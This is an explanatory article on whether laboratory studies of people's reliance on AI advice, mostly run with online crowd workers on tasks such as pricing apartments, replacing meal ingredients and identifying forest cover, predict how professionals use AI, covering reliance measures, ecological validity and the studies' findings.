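# Do laboratory studies of AI reliance predict how experts use AI? Simplified tasks, lay participants and real decisions

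## What is AI reliance, and what would make an experiment on it ecologically valid?

AI decision support is software that offers a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. A radiologist may see a computer's reading of a scan before signing a report, and a judge may see a score for the chance that a defendant will be rearrested. AI reliance is the degree to which the person's decision follows the advice, which an observer can measure by comparing the two. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that trust and reliance can differ. A person may trust a system highly only because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

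Much of what researchers believe about reliance comes from online experiments with lay participants, who have no training in the decision and usually sign up through a platform that pays for short tasks. They estimate house prices, judge meals or classify forest cover. But the worry about AI advice is mostly about domain experts, such as doctors, child-welfare workers and judges, who trained for the decision and make it at work. Whether the results also hold for experts depends partly on what the experiments measure and partly on what makes an experiment resemble a real decision.

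### The advice-and-revision experiment

Suppose Ana signs up for an experiment in which she predicts whether used cars will pass their annual safety inspection. For each of 40 cars, she sees its age, mileage and repair history and gives her answer. She then sees an AI system's answer and can keep her own or change it. The researchers know how each inspection turned out, so they can score her first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer.

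This two-step procedure follows what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which one party decides after hearing from another. In a concurrent design, participants instead see the item and the advice together and give a single answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step procedure and 4 used a concurrent one (some papers contained both).

The two-step design is popular because the first answer records what Ana would have decided alone, which lets researchers tell whether she followed the advice or already agreed with it. But the design also makes her commit to an opinion before she sees the advice, and not every workplace does that. Where software displays its score as soon as the file opens, the user may never form an independent view, in which case revising an opinion in an experiment is a somewhat different activity from what the user does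 at work.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the weight of advice

Appropriate reliance is following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. With enough cases, each can be measured as a rate.

Suppose the AI is right about 30 of Ana's 40 cars and wrong about 10. Her final answers match the advice on 24 of the 30 and on 6 of the 10. Her over-reliance rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, and her under-reliance rate is 6 out of 30, or 20 percent. She responded appropriately to 28 of the 40 pieces of advice, or 70 percent. In a yes/no task, this figure equals her final accuracy, since rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one.

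Ana's over-reliance rate of 60 percent can include mistakes that the AI did not cause. Suppose that on 5 of the 10 cars where the AI was wrong, Ana had already made the same mistake herself. On the other 5 she started out right, and she gave up her correct answer only once. The advice then misled her on only one of the six cars counted as over-reliance. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take first answers into account, and Raees and Papangelis found them in about half of the studies they reviewed. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong.

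If Ana began wrong on 10 of the 30 cars where the AI was right, and switched on 4 of them, her complete record looks like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, as a share of all wrong advice | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all initial disagreements | 1 ÷ 15 | 7% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of all right advice | 6 ÷ 30 | 20% |
| Relative AI reliance | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
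| Relative self-reliance | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Accuracy before advice | 25 ÷ 40 | 62.5% |
| Accuracy after advice | 28 ÷ 40 | 70% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |

The second row uses the definition in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which is the number of correct first answers that the person changed to incorrect ones, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Depending on the definition, two laboratories could therefore observe the same behaviour and report over-reliance of 60 percent and 7 percent. The bottom rows show that the advice helped Ana but that she would have done better still by accepting all of it, which is a common result. She and her AI did not reach complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

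Many experiments ask for a number instead of a yes or no, and for these the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If Ana first prices a car at £6,000, the AI suggests £8,000 and she settles on £6,500, the weight of advice is 500 / 2,000, or 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the AI's figure. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't account for whether the advice was good. If the car sells for £6,100, the advice moved Ana away from a nearly correct estimate, but the weight of advice is still 0.25, as it would be if the car sold for £8,000.

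This measure is also hard to apply to expert work, where the decision is often a choice between actions. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a study that asked physicians to rate on a continuous scale how likely they were to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug. In practice, a physician either prescribes it or does not. A weight of advice of 0.25 on such a scale might reverse many prescriptions or none, depending on how close the physicians' initial ratings were to the point at which they would prescribe the drug.

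### What "ecological validity" has meant

People who doubt that we can learn much about professionals from Ana's behaviour usually complain that the experiment lacks ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term in the 1940s for something more specific, the correlation between a cue a person can observe and what that person is trying to judge.

Dhami and colleagues illustrate the idea with a judge who must decide whether to release a defendant on bail. The judge cannot observe whether the defendant will abscond, but can observe cues such as the offence and the defendant's age and ties to the community. If defendants with weak community ties abscond more often than others, community ties have some ecological validity as a cue, and the stronger the correlation, the higher the validity. No cue is perfect, because some people with a permanent address abscond and some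 without one do not.

In these terms, AI advice is one more cue, and its ecological validity is how closely it tracks the outcome. Relying on it appropriately means weighting it roughly according to that validity, alongside the other cues. Brunswik assumed that people learn the validity of cues through experience. An experienced judge has had years to do this, though perhaps with patchy feedback, whereas Ana has had 40 cars to learn from. Dhami and colleagues make the related point that novices in general have no settled way of making the judgment for a researcher to capture.

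Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for making an experiment resemble the world outside it. Researchers should sample the cases in a study from the environment they want to draw conclusions about, just as they sample participants from a population. Decades later, his student Kenneth Hammond explained in *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) that results generalise only to what the researcher has sampled, and that psychologists applied this rule to people but ignored it for situations. Brunswik called this a "double standard". Hammond's standard example is research on how well people judge the character of others, in which psychologists would have up to several hundred participants all judge the same person. Such a study supports a conclusion about how well people judge that one person, but provides very little evidence about how well they judge people in general.

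Reliance experiments are open to the same objection. A study with 300 participants and 12 cases samples many people but few cases, so its result may depend largely on which 12 cases were chosen. The AI's errors also need sampling. Researchers need many instances of wrong advice to measure over-reliance, and may be tempted to include more than the real system would produce.

In Brunswik's 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks and stopped her at random moments. In 180 situations, she estimated the size of whatever she was looking at. Few studies since have sampled real situations so thoroughly. Where such sampling is impractical, Hammond allowed researchers to construct cases, provided that the cues keep their natural range, frequencies and correlations with each other and with the outcome. The factorial designs usual in psychology remove the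 correlations between cues by combining every level of each cue with every level of the others, so a one-year-old car with 200,000 miles on it appears as often as a ten-year-old car with the same mileage.

Even Brunswik's followers mostly combined cues factorially when they invented cases. Dhami and colleagues examined 143 studies of how people weigh cues, 74 of them by researchers who cited Brunswik or the literature that grew out of his work. Of those 74 studies, 42 used invented cases. Among these, 33 combined the cues factorially, without screening out unrealistic combinations, and only 3 preserved the structure of the real environment. Dhami and colleagues suspect this is because studying the real task first takes a good deal of work and standard regression methods work better with a few uncorrelated cues. Using real cases is possible, though. In 1987 Hammond and colleagues had 21 highway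 engineers judge the safety of 40 real highways, described by 10 cues taken from official records and video, and could compare the judgments with actual accident rates.

### The looser modern meaning, and a usable one

Over time, "ecological validity" stopped referring to cues and came to cover what had been called representative design. Most researchers now use it to mean that an experiment resembles real life, that its results apply there, or both. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, argue that in this form the term is too vague to settle anything. Critics tend to call an experiment artificial or simple, but there is no agreed measure of either. In 1899 the psychologist Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not named a single concrete thing wrong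 with them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this point and want researchers to specify the context they care about instead of appealing to the "real world". The loose usage persists. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a 2026 review, puts 10 studies, 14.1 percent of its sample, in a group that used "ecological" mainly to signal real-world relevance.

Their advice suggests keeping the term "ecological validity" but defining it more narrowly, as how well a study's task, information, participants and conditions match those of the decisions it is meant to inform. For a study meant to inform radiology, one can ask whether participants make a diagnosis or do a proxy task, such as predicting what the AI will say, whether they see the full scan and the patient's history, whether they are radiologists, and whether they work under a normal caseload on decisions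 that affect real patients. A critic who calls the study unrealistic has to say which of the four doesn't match.

A finding has external validity if the cause-and-effect relationship it describes holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks and convenience samples among the threats to external validity, and recommends treating any single study as evidence about one configuration of users, task and system. Good ecological validity makes it more plausible that a finding will hold for the real decision the study resembles, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the findings of a highly realistic study of radiologists at one hospital may not hold at another hospital nearby.

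Conversely, a bare experiment can predict behaviour well. Neuropsychologists, who need to know whether a patient's test scores predict how the patient copes at home, have separate terms for resemblance and prediction. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a 2024 review of schizophrenia research, uses "verisimilitude" for a test's resemblance to everyday demands, which is a matter of judgment, and defines ecological validity by how well the test predicts everyday functioning. Berkowitz and Donnerstein, in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), gave surface realism even less weight. They argued that what matters is the meaning participants give to the situation and to their own actions, and that whether a laboratory result generalises is an empirical question. For AI reliance, that would mean checking laboratory results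 against what experts do, which is harder than judging how artificial the experiment looks.

### Four things that might transfer

The question of whether a laboratory result "transfers" to experts combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. Suppose researchers extend Ana's experiment with two interventions. Requiring participants to write down a reason before they see the advice cuts over-reliance from 60 to 45 percent. Displaying the AI's confidence cuts it to 55 percent. The researchers conclude that people follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort. They now want to draw conclusions about professional vehicle inspectors.

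The level of reliance, the 60 percent itself, is probably the least likely to carry over. It depends on how often the AI errs and on which cars. It also depends on the inspector's skill, regardless of attitudes to AI. Most of Ana's over-reliance came from making the same mistakes as the system. An inspector who makes fewer mistakes unaided would score lower even if he or she responded to disagreement exactly as Ana does.

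The claim that writing a reason reduces over-reliance is about the direction of an effect. It can hold for inspectors even if their over-reliance starts at 20 percent instead of 60. But the effect can also disappear, for instance if inspectors already reason through each car before looking at the screen, so that the requirement adds nothing.

The ranking of interventions is the claim that writing a reason works better than displaying confidence, which is a more demanding claim than one about the direction of their effects. Both interventions might help inspectors, but the ranking could reverse if inspectors gain little from writing reasons and use a confidence figure better than Ana does. The ranking often matters most to anyone choosing which feature to build.

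The mechanism, or explanation, is that people avoid checking because it takes effort. This might well operate in inspectors too, but something the laboratory left out, such as legal liability for a car that later crashes, might outweigh it.

### What artificial experiments are good for

The best-known defence of artificial experiments is the psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Mook argued that critics often attack experimenters for failing at something they never attempted. An experimenter may want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, not to predict behaviour outside it. An artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. The usual example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to harm another person. W. W. Norton's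 textbook *The Criteria of Sound Research* notes that few people ever face this situation, but still credits the study with showing why such things have happened.

Of the four claims about Ana, Mook's argument defends the one about mechanism. If the effort theory is right, making advice easier to check should reduce over-reliance among Ana and her fellow participants. If it doesn't, that counts against the theory, however little the participants resemble inspectors. If it does, the researchers have shown that effort can produce over-reliance. The argument defends the claim about the direction of the effect only as a test of the theory within the laboratory. It doesn't defend the claims about level or ranking, because both are about how much and how often.

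Mook also suggested that artificiality sometimes strengthens a generalisation. For example, one could argue that if Ana follows bad advice when she has plenty of time, a hurried inspector surely will too. This is reasonable, but it requires judging how each difference between them affects reliance. Ana has more time than the inspector, but she also has much less reason to care, which could make her more likely to follow bad advice.

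Hammond regarded the position that experimenters need not generalise as an impasse, and asked authors and editors to make clear where they stand on it. That request seems right for reliance research. A paper that tests a theory of advice-taking can rely on Mook's argument that it need not generalise, but a paper that recommends an interface for hospitals cannot, because it makes the kind of claim about the outside world that Mook set aside.

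Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of the 22 used novices. The tasks included classifying birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews, but some were decisions that professionals normally make. Crowd workers chose drug prescriptions in two of the studies and predicted reoffending in another. About half of the 22 acknowledged the limits of recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise. The review drew largely on human-computer interaction venues and left out papers that reported only accuracy or agreement with the AI, so it represents that field fairly but does not cover all research on experts and AI.

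Seven of the studies also simulated the AI. This accepted technique lets researchers control when the advice is wrong. But a real model's errors may or may not fall on the cases that people find hard, and Ana's record shows how much that overlap can affect the measured rate. The samples were large, averaging about 309 participants per study. By Hammond's rule, recruiting more people from the same platforms would make the results more precise for lay participants, but the studies would still include no doctors, child-welfare workers or judges.

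## What did the house-price, nutrition and forest-cover experiments find?

Several ideas that still shape research on AI reliance come from online experiments published between 2018 and 2021. One is that explaining an AI's advice does little to stop people following it when it is wrong. Another is that people catch more of an AI's mistakes if something makes them think before accepting its advice. The participants were crowd workers who priced New York apartments, decided how to remove carbohydrates from photographed meals or predicted which trees grew in an area.

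### Why researchers chose these tasks

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain that access to judges and clinicians is difficult and costly, and that they chose nutrition because laypeople can approach it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, chose house prices partly because many people have thought about buying a home. They also considered laypeople worth studying for their own sake, since many might use such models or be affected by them. Across four experiments, they paid 3,800 people flat fees of $1.00 to $2.50, about $7,300 in total before any platform charges.

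These tasks also have known answers, such as an apartment's recorded sale price, so researchers can score every estimate. A judge's decision to detain a defendant is much harder to score, because the judge never finds out whether the defendant would have absconded.

Finally, wrong advice does no harm here, because a crowd worker who follows it is only deciding, for example, whether to leave rice on an imaginary plate. A hospital could not deliberately give its doctors bad advice about current patients, but researchers can safely give doctors bad advice about past patients. The risk of harm therefore rules out such experiments on live decisions, but not on experts.

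### Pricing New York apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Most also had help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers built the model from sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015, and it explained 82 percent of the variation in prices.

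What differed between groups was how the researchers presented the model. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw a "black box" that displayed only the prediction. Some had a version that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only bathrooms and floor area. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one. A fifth group had no model at all. The transparent two-feature version was simple enough for participants to work out in their heads:

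predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then judged twelve more without feedback, each time guessing what the model would predict, seeing its prediction and estimating the sale price themselves. Ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, which the researchers chose so that the model's errors covered their usual range, from roughly $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high.

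Seeing the two-feature formula made people much better at guessing the model's predictions, but it did not make them follow those predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5, meaning chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed). The researchers had sized the experiment to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. Guessing the model's output is a proxy task, and success at it was a poor guide to how people would use the model. A 2020 nutrition study had found the same mismatch. On the ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate on average than participants without one, but, like Ana, they would have done better still by copying the advice.

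The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them badly. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weight on bathrooms nevertheless stayed closer to the inflated price than those with a black-box model did (p = 0.003), and participants with either kind of model priced the apartment higher than those with none. A second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as large to match typical American homes, gave much the same results.

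In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard that a model existed, then went through them again with the model's predictions and could revise their answers. This resembles the two-step procedure Ana followed. With this design, the researchers no longer found any harm from transparency (p = 0.85 for the three-bathroom apartment). The weight of advice was about the same for the simple transparent model as for the complex black box. Attributing the black-box predictions to a human expert instead of a model also made no detectable difference.

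For each apartment in a pilot for this experiment, participants gave a first estimate, saw the model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Those with the transparent two-feature model soon began to give first estimates that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned the formula. After someone has used a system for a while, their first answer may therefore no longer show what they would have decided alone, and professionals may use the same system for years.

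Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for why transparency did harm in the first two experiments and not in the third. The weights on the screen might have distracted people from the odd layout, or guessing the model's prediction first might have pulled their own estimates up. In the first two experiments, participants could still see that guess when they gave their final estimate, and people who knew the formula had guessed high. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing step, and transparency still did harm, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, participants moved further from the model's price, and the difference between transparent and opaque models was no longer detectable.

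Transparency made over-reliance worse in three of the four experiments, and only when nothing else prompted people to look at the apartment itself. It's unclear how often this would happen with a valuer, who would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a red message. The evidence on badly wrong advice is also thin by Hammond's standard that a study supports conclusions only about the kinds of situations it sampled. Although thousands of people took part, the result about odd layouts comes from only three apartments, two of them invented.

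Apartments like these are isolated exceptions. A bigger problem arises when the cases a model is used on differ systematically from its training data, which statisticians call covariate shift. This would happen if an estate agent began using a model trained on Upper West Side sales to price apartments in Queens. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. A valuer should be better able than a crowd worker to recognise when a model is being used on cases unlike its training data.

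### Explaining the price of a Dutch house

Researchers still use house prices to compare explanations. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in early 2025 with 236 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw ten facts about each house, from a synthetic dataset based on the Dutch market. The AI was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and is too complex to display as a formula. It explained 77 percent of the variation in prices among houses it had not trained on, but the researchers did not tell participants this. They kept the model's accuracy moderate so that participants would have a reason to think for themselves. Each participant earned £1.50, and a higher score improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

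The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. A control group saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw feature importance scores, which measure how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The other two groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how the house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less. One of these groups saw point counterfactuals, which give a single alternative, such as a living area of 95 square metres instead of 110, and the other saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range, such as 90 to 98 square metres.

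For the first 20 houses, participants saw the prediction and any explanation, then estimated the price. Only the interval group had significantly smaller errors than the control group. Here are the estimated effects, in standardised units where a negative number means a smaller error:

| Explanation | Effect on error, compared with no explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | No (p = 0.163) |
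| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | No (p = 0.079) |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between any two kinds of explanation, so their tests don't support their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior to the other kinds. The interval group differed significantly from the control group and the point group narrowly missed significance, but the two estimated effects are close. The experiment gives some evidence that interval explanations help lay participants price houses. It doesn't establish a ranking of explanations even for these participants, so there is no ranking yet to apply to valuers.

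For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. The four groups did about equally well. People seem to have needed the interval explanations on the screen to get any benefit from them.

In the last 30 trials, participants looked at a house and chose whether to price it themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group did. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts, this difference disappeared, and all four groups chose the AI most of the time. Röber and colleagues call this choice "demonstrated trust", but it is a form of reliance in which participants committed themselves before seeing the AI's figure, so they couldn't check it against the house. This differs from a valuer reading a figure and then accepting or adjusting it.

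Men made larger errors than women and chose the AI less often, and neither education, age nor experience with AI explained the difference. The researchers also worry that the long, demanding task may have reduced the motivation of participants, who were doing it online for a small payment. They had included ten facts because real applications often have at least that many. Making a task more realistic may therefore make crowd workers less attentive.

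### Replacing an ingredient in a meal

In the nutrition experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people would over-rely on AI less if the interface made them think. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick, intuitive judgment at the moment of decision. Examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

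Participants had to make a photographed meal lower in carbohydrates. They chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement with a similar flavour, each from a menu of about ten. The simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates on 75 percent of the questions. On the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and recommended replacing the second-largest source, which contained few carbohydrates. A participant who looked carefully at the photograph could therefore catch the mistake.

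The researchers compared six versions of the interface:

- With no AI, participants saw only the photograph and the menus.
- Two simple versions displayed the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain.
- Three cognitive forcing versions delayed the same suggestion and explanation. Participants had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first.

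The analysis covers 199 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each of whom used one or two of these six interfaces. (Everyone used two interfaces in all, but the researchers also ran three exploratory designs whose results they did not report.) The researchers had already excluded 49 others who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. The study took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. These are the average results:

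| Measure | No AI | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it on questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient on those questions | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the best full substitution, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found it on questions where the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

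On the questions the AI got wrong (second row), people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, while people who saw its advice immediately did so only 8 percent of the time. The advice therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points. The other wrong answers may include mistakes that people would have made anyway, as Ana often did with her cars. Cognitive forcing more than tripled the 8 percent, but accuracy was still well below that of people working alone.

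Forcing did not improve overall performance, however. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the carbohydrate source about 72 percent of the time with simple explanations and 67 percent with forcing. People seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. That balance depends on the AI's error rate, which the researchers chose. If the AI were wrong on only one question in twenty and people behaved in the same way, simple explanations would produce better results, at about 69 percent compared with 65 percent. People would probably behave somewhat differently with a more reliable AI, but the benefit of forcing in a hospital would still depend on how often the hospital's system errs and how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one.

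Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants who scored high and low, split at the median, on a short questionnaire about need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On the questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of best full substitutions from 2 to 11 percent in the high group. In the low group, the rise from 3 to about 6 percent was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing may widen the gap between the groups. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the carbohydrate source, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent, which makes the widening less clear.

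Participants' preference for using the systems did not differ significantly between simple explanations and forcing, with average ratings of 3.78 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. They did find the forcing versions more complex. The evidence for a trade-off between preference and performance comes mainly from correlations, in which people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. It also comes from the high group, which benefited most from forcing but whose average preference rating fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with it.

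One of the three forcing versions in the nutrition experiment asked people to answer before they saw the advice, which is also the standard procedure in reliance experiments. If answering first reduces over-reliance, most of those experiments may understate over-reliance in workplaces that show the advice immediately. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, because the harm from transparency disappeared when people priced the apartments first. The nutrition results can't confirm it because they pool the three forcing versions, which did not differ significantly from one another, rather than isolating the effect of answering first.

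Of the three studies, this one probably has the best claim to have found a mechanism that also operates in experts. Earlier medical research that didn't involve AI had suggested that cognitive forcing makes diagnoses more accurate. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single task with nothing at stake, but they expect their results to generalise because experts also take mental shortcuts. That is a reasonable argument about why people over-rely on AI, but it gives no reason to expect the same drop, from 64 to 48 percent, among dietitians.

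Later research has also looked at what people learn from AI advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an experiment with 628 participants. Some saw the usual kind of explanation, which justifies only the AI's choice. Others saw one that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. The contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide independently, without reducing accuracy. A profession that uses a system every day may care more about this ability than about any single decision.

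### Identifying forest cover

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested whether the same explanations work equally well in different subject areas. They judged each explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when the model was uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. Calibrated trust here is close to appropriate reliance.

Wang and Yin asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and another 561 to predict whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. They chose these tasks because people's knowledge of the two subjects differs. In a pilot study, 83 percent of participants reported knowing more about reoffending than about tree species.

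Each participant worked through 32 cases, some where the model was confident and some where it was not, using the same two-step procedure as Ana. A control group saw only the model's predictions, and the other groups also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- Feature importance ranks the facts by how much they matter to the model in general.
- Feature contribution breaks down how much each fact pushed this particular prediction up or down.
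- Nearest neighbours are similar past cases, with their outcomes.
- Counterfactuals describe what would have to change for the model to give the opposite answer.

A survey at the end tested how well participants understood the model and asked how well they thought they understood it.

In the forest-cover task, many of the explanations met none of the three criteria. In the reoffending task, feature contribution met more of them than the other kinds of explanation did, even when the underlying model was complex. Wang and Yin attribute the difference to participants' knowledge of the subject. This is plausible, because people can only use an explanation to spot a mistake if they can tell good reasons from bad. Most people have some idea whether a model should put great weight on a defendant's age, but few have any idea how much weight it should put on the physical features of a hillside.

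If explanations are more useful to people who know the topic, an experiment on forest cover might find an explanation useless that would have helped a forester. Laboratory studies with unfamiliar topics would then tend to underestimate how much explanations can help professionals. But the evidence is weaker than 1,343 participants might suggest, because it covers only two topics. Reoffending and forest cover differ in many ways besides familiarity, including how predictable they are and how strongly people feel about them. Participants also rated their own familiarity. Someone who has read news stories about crime may feel more familiar with reoffending than with forest cover, yet know far less about defendants than a judge does.

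### What a valuer, dietitian or forester would have

Professionals would bring more to these decisions than general experience. They would usually also have information that the participants did not:

| Task | What participants had | What a professional could also use |
|---|---|---|
| Price a New York apartment | Eight facts and usually a model's prediction | A viewing, the state of repair, recent sales in the same building, and the chance to check whether "three bathrooms" is a typing error |
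| Price a Dutch house | Up to ten facts and, in some trials, a prediction | An inspection, knowledge of the street, and experience of what it costs to maintain a protected building |
| Replace an ingredient | A photograph, two menus and usually a suggestion | The client's medical history, medication, budget and tastes, the size of the portion, and the chance to ask what is in the dish |
| Identify forest cover | A description of an area and a prediction | A site visit, aerial photographs, earlier surveys, and knowledge of which species grow in the region |

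In the house-price studies, participants had almost no information about a property that the full model lacked, so most of them would have done best to copy it. A valuer who has seen damp in the walls has a good reason to depart from the model. A rate of agreement that is too low for a crowd worker could therefore be too high for a valuer. The nutrition task is closer to professional work in this respect, because participants could use the photograph to discover that the AI had missed an ingredient.

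Recruiting valuers or dietitians into these experiments would show whether training changes how people respond to advice, but it could also misrepresent their skill. In the nutrition study, the best replacement was the one that scored highest on a formula combining the reduction in carbohydrates with the overlap in flavour molecules between the original ingredient and its replacement. A dietitian who chose something the client would be more likely to eat could be marked wrong. The prices of the Dutch houses are synthetic, so a valuer's knowledge of the Utrecht market would help only where the dataset reproduces that market accurately.

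## Do the findings survive a change of task?

A hospital ward differs from an online experiment in the task, the people and the conditions. Researchers can change the task alone much more easily than all three, by giving similar participants something different to do. A finding that doesn't carry over from one laboratory task to another is a poor guide to what happens in a hospital. The explanations Wang and Yin tested, for example, helped people predict reoffending more than they helped people identify forest cover.

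### Predicting the AI's answer or making the decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested a very small change of task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, a year before the low-carbohydrate experiment. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and the same kinds of explanation, but gave participants a different question in each. In one, the proxy task, participants predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the other, they judged this themselves with the AI's help.

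The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 75 percent of the time. Each participant saw one type of explanation for half of the meals and another type for the rest. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar, while ingredient lists named the main foods it had recognised. Either type could expose a mistake. For example, the AI confused churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, and mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

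The analysis covers 183 Mechanical Turk workers who predicted the AI's answers and 102 who made decisions. Of the 102, 65 saw explanations, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation and 18 had no AI. The results for people who saw explanations were:

| Measure | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredient lists | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
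| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The ranking of the two explanations by trust and preference reversed when the question changed. The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up.

Accuracy on the proxy task also did not predict accuracy on the decisions. People predicted the AI's output equally well with either explanation, at 64 percent overall. When they made the decisions themselves, they caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes with examples than with ingredient lists, and did about equally well with both when the AI was right. Yet they trusted the AI with ingredient lists more, preferred it and more often called it more helpful. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the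 version that led to more mistakes. People doing the proxy task preferred the examples, which would have led the designer to the better choice, although they were no more accurate with them.

Ratings were more useful for comparing any explanation with none. People who saw an explanation trusted the AI more and made better decisions, with 74 percent correct compared with 68 percent. Even 74 percent was no better than the AI alone. People without the AI got 46 percent right, about what guessing would produce on yes/no questions. A dietitian would presumably do much better unaided and so have less to gain from the AI.

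Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. It is hard to predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, so people doing the proxy task favoured the explanation that took less thought, and most found examples easier. People making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the answer. The researchers suspect that many did so when they saw an ingredient list, or that a list made the AI look more competent. They didn't track how closely people read the explanations in either experiment, so this is a guess, though it fits the same laboratory's later findings on cognitive forcing.

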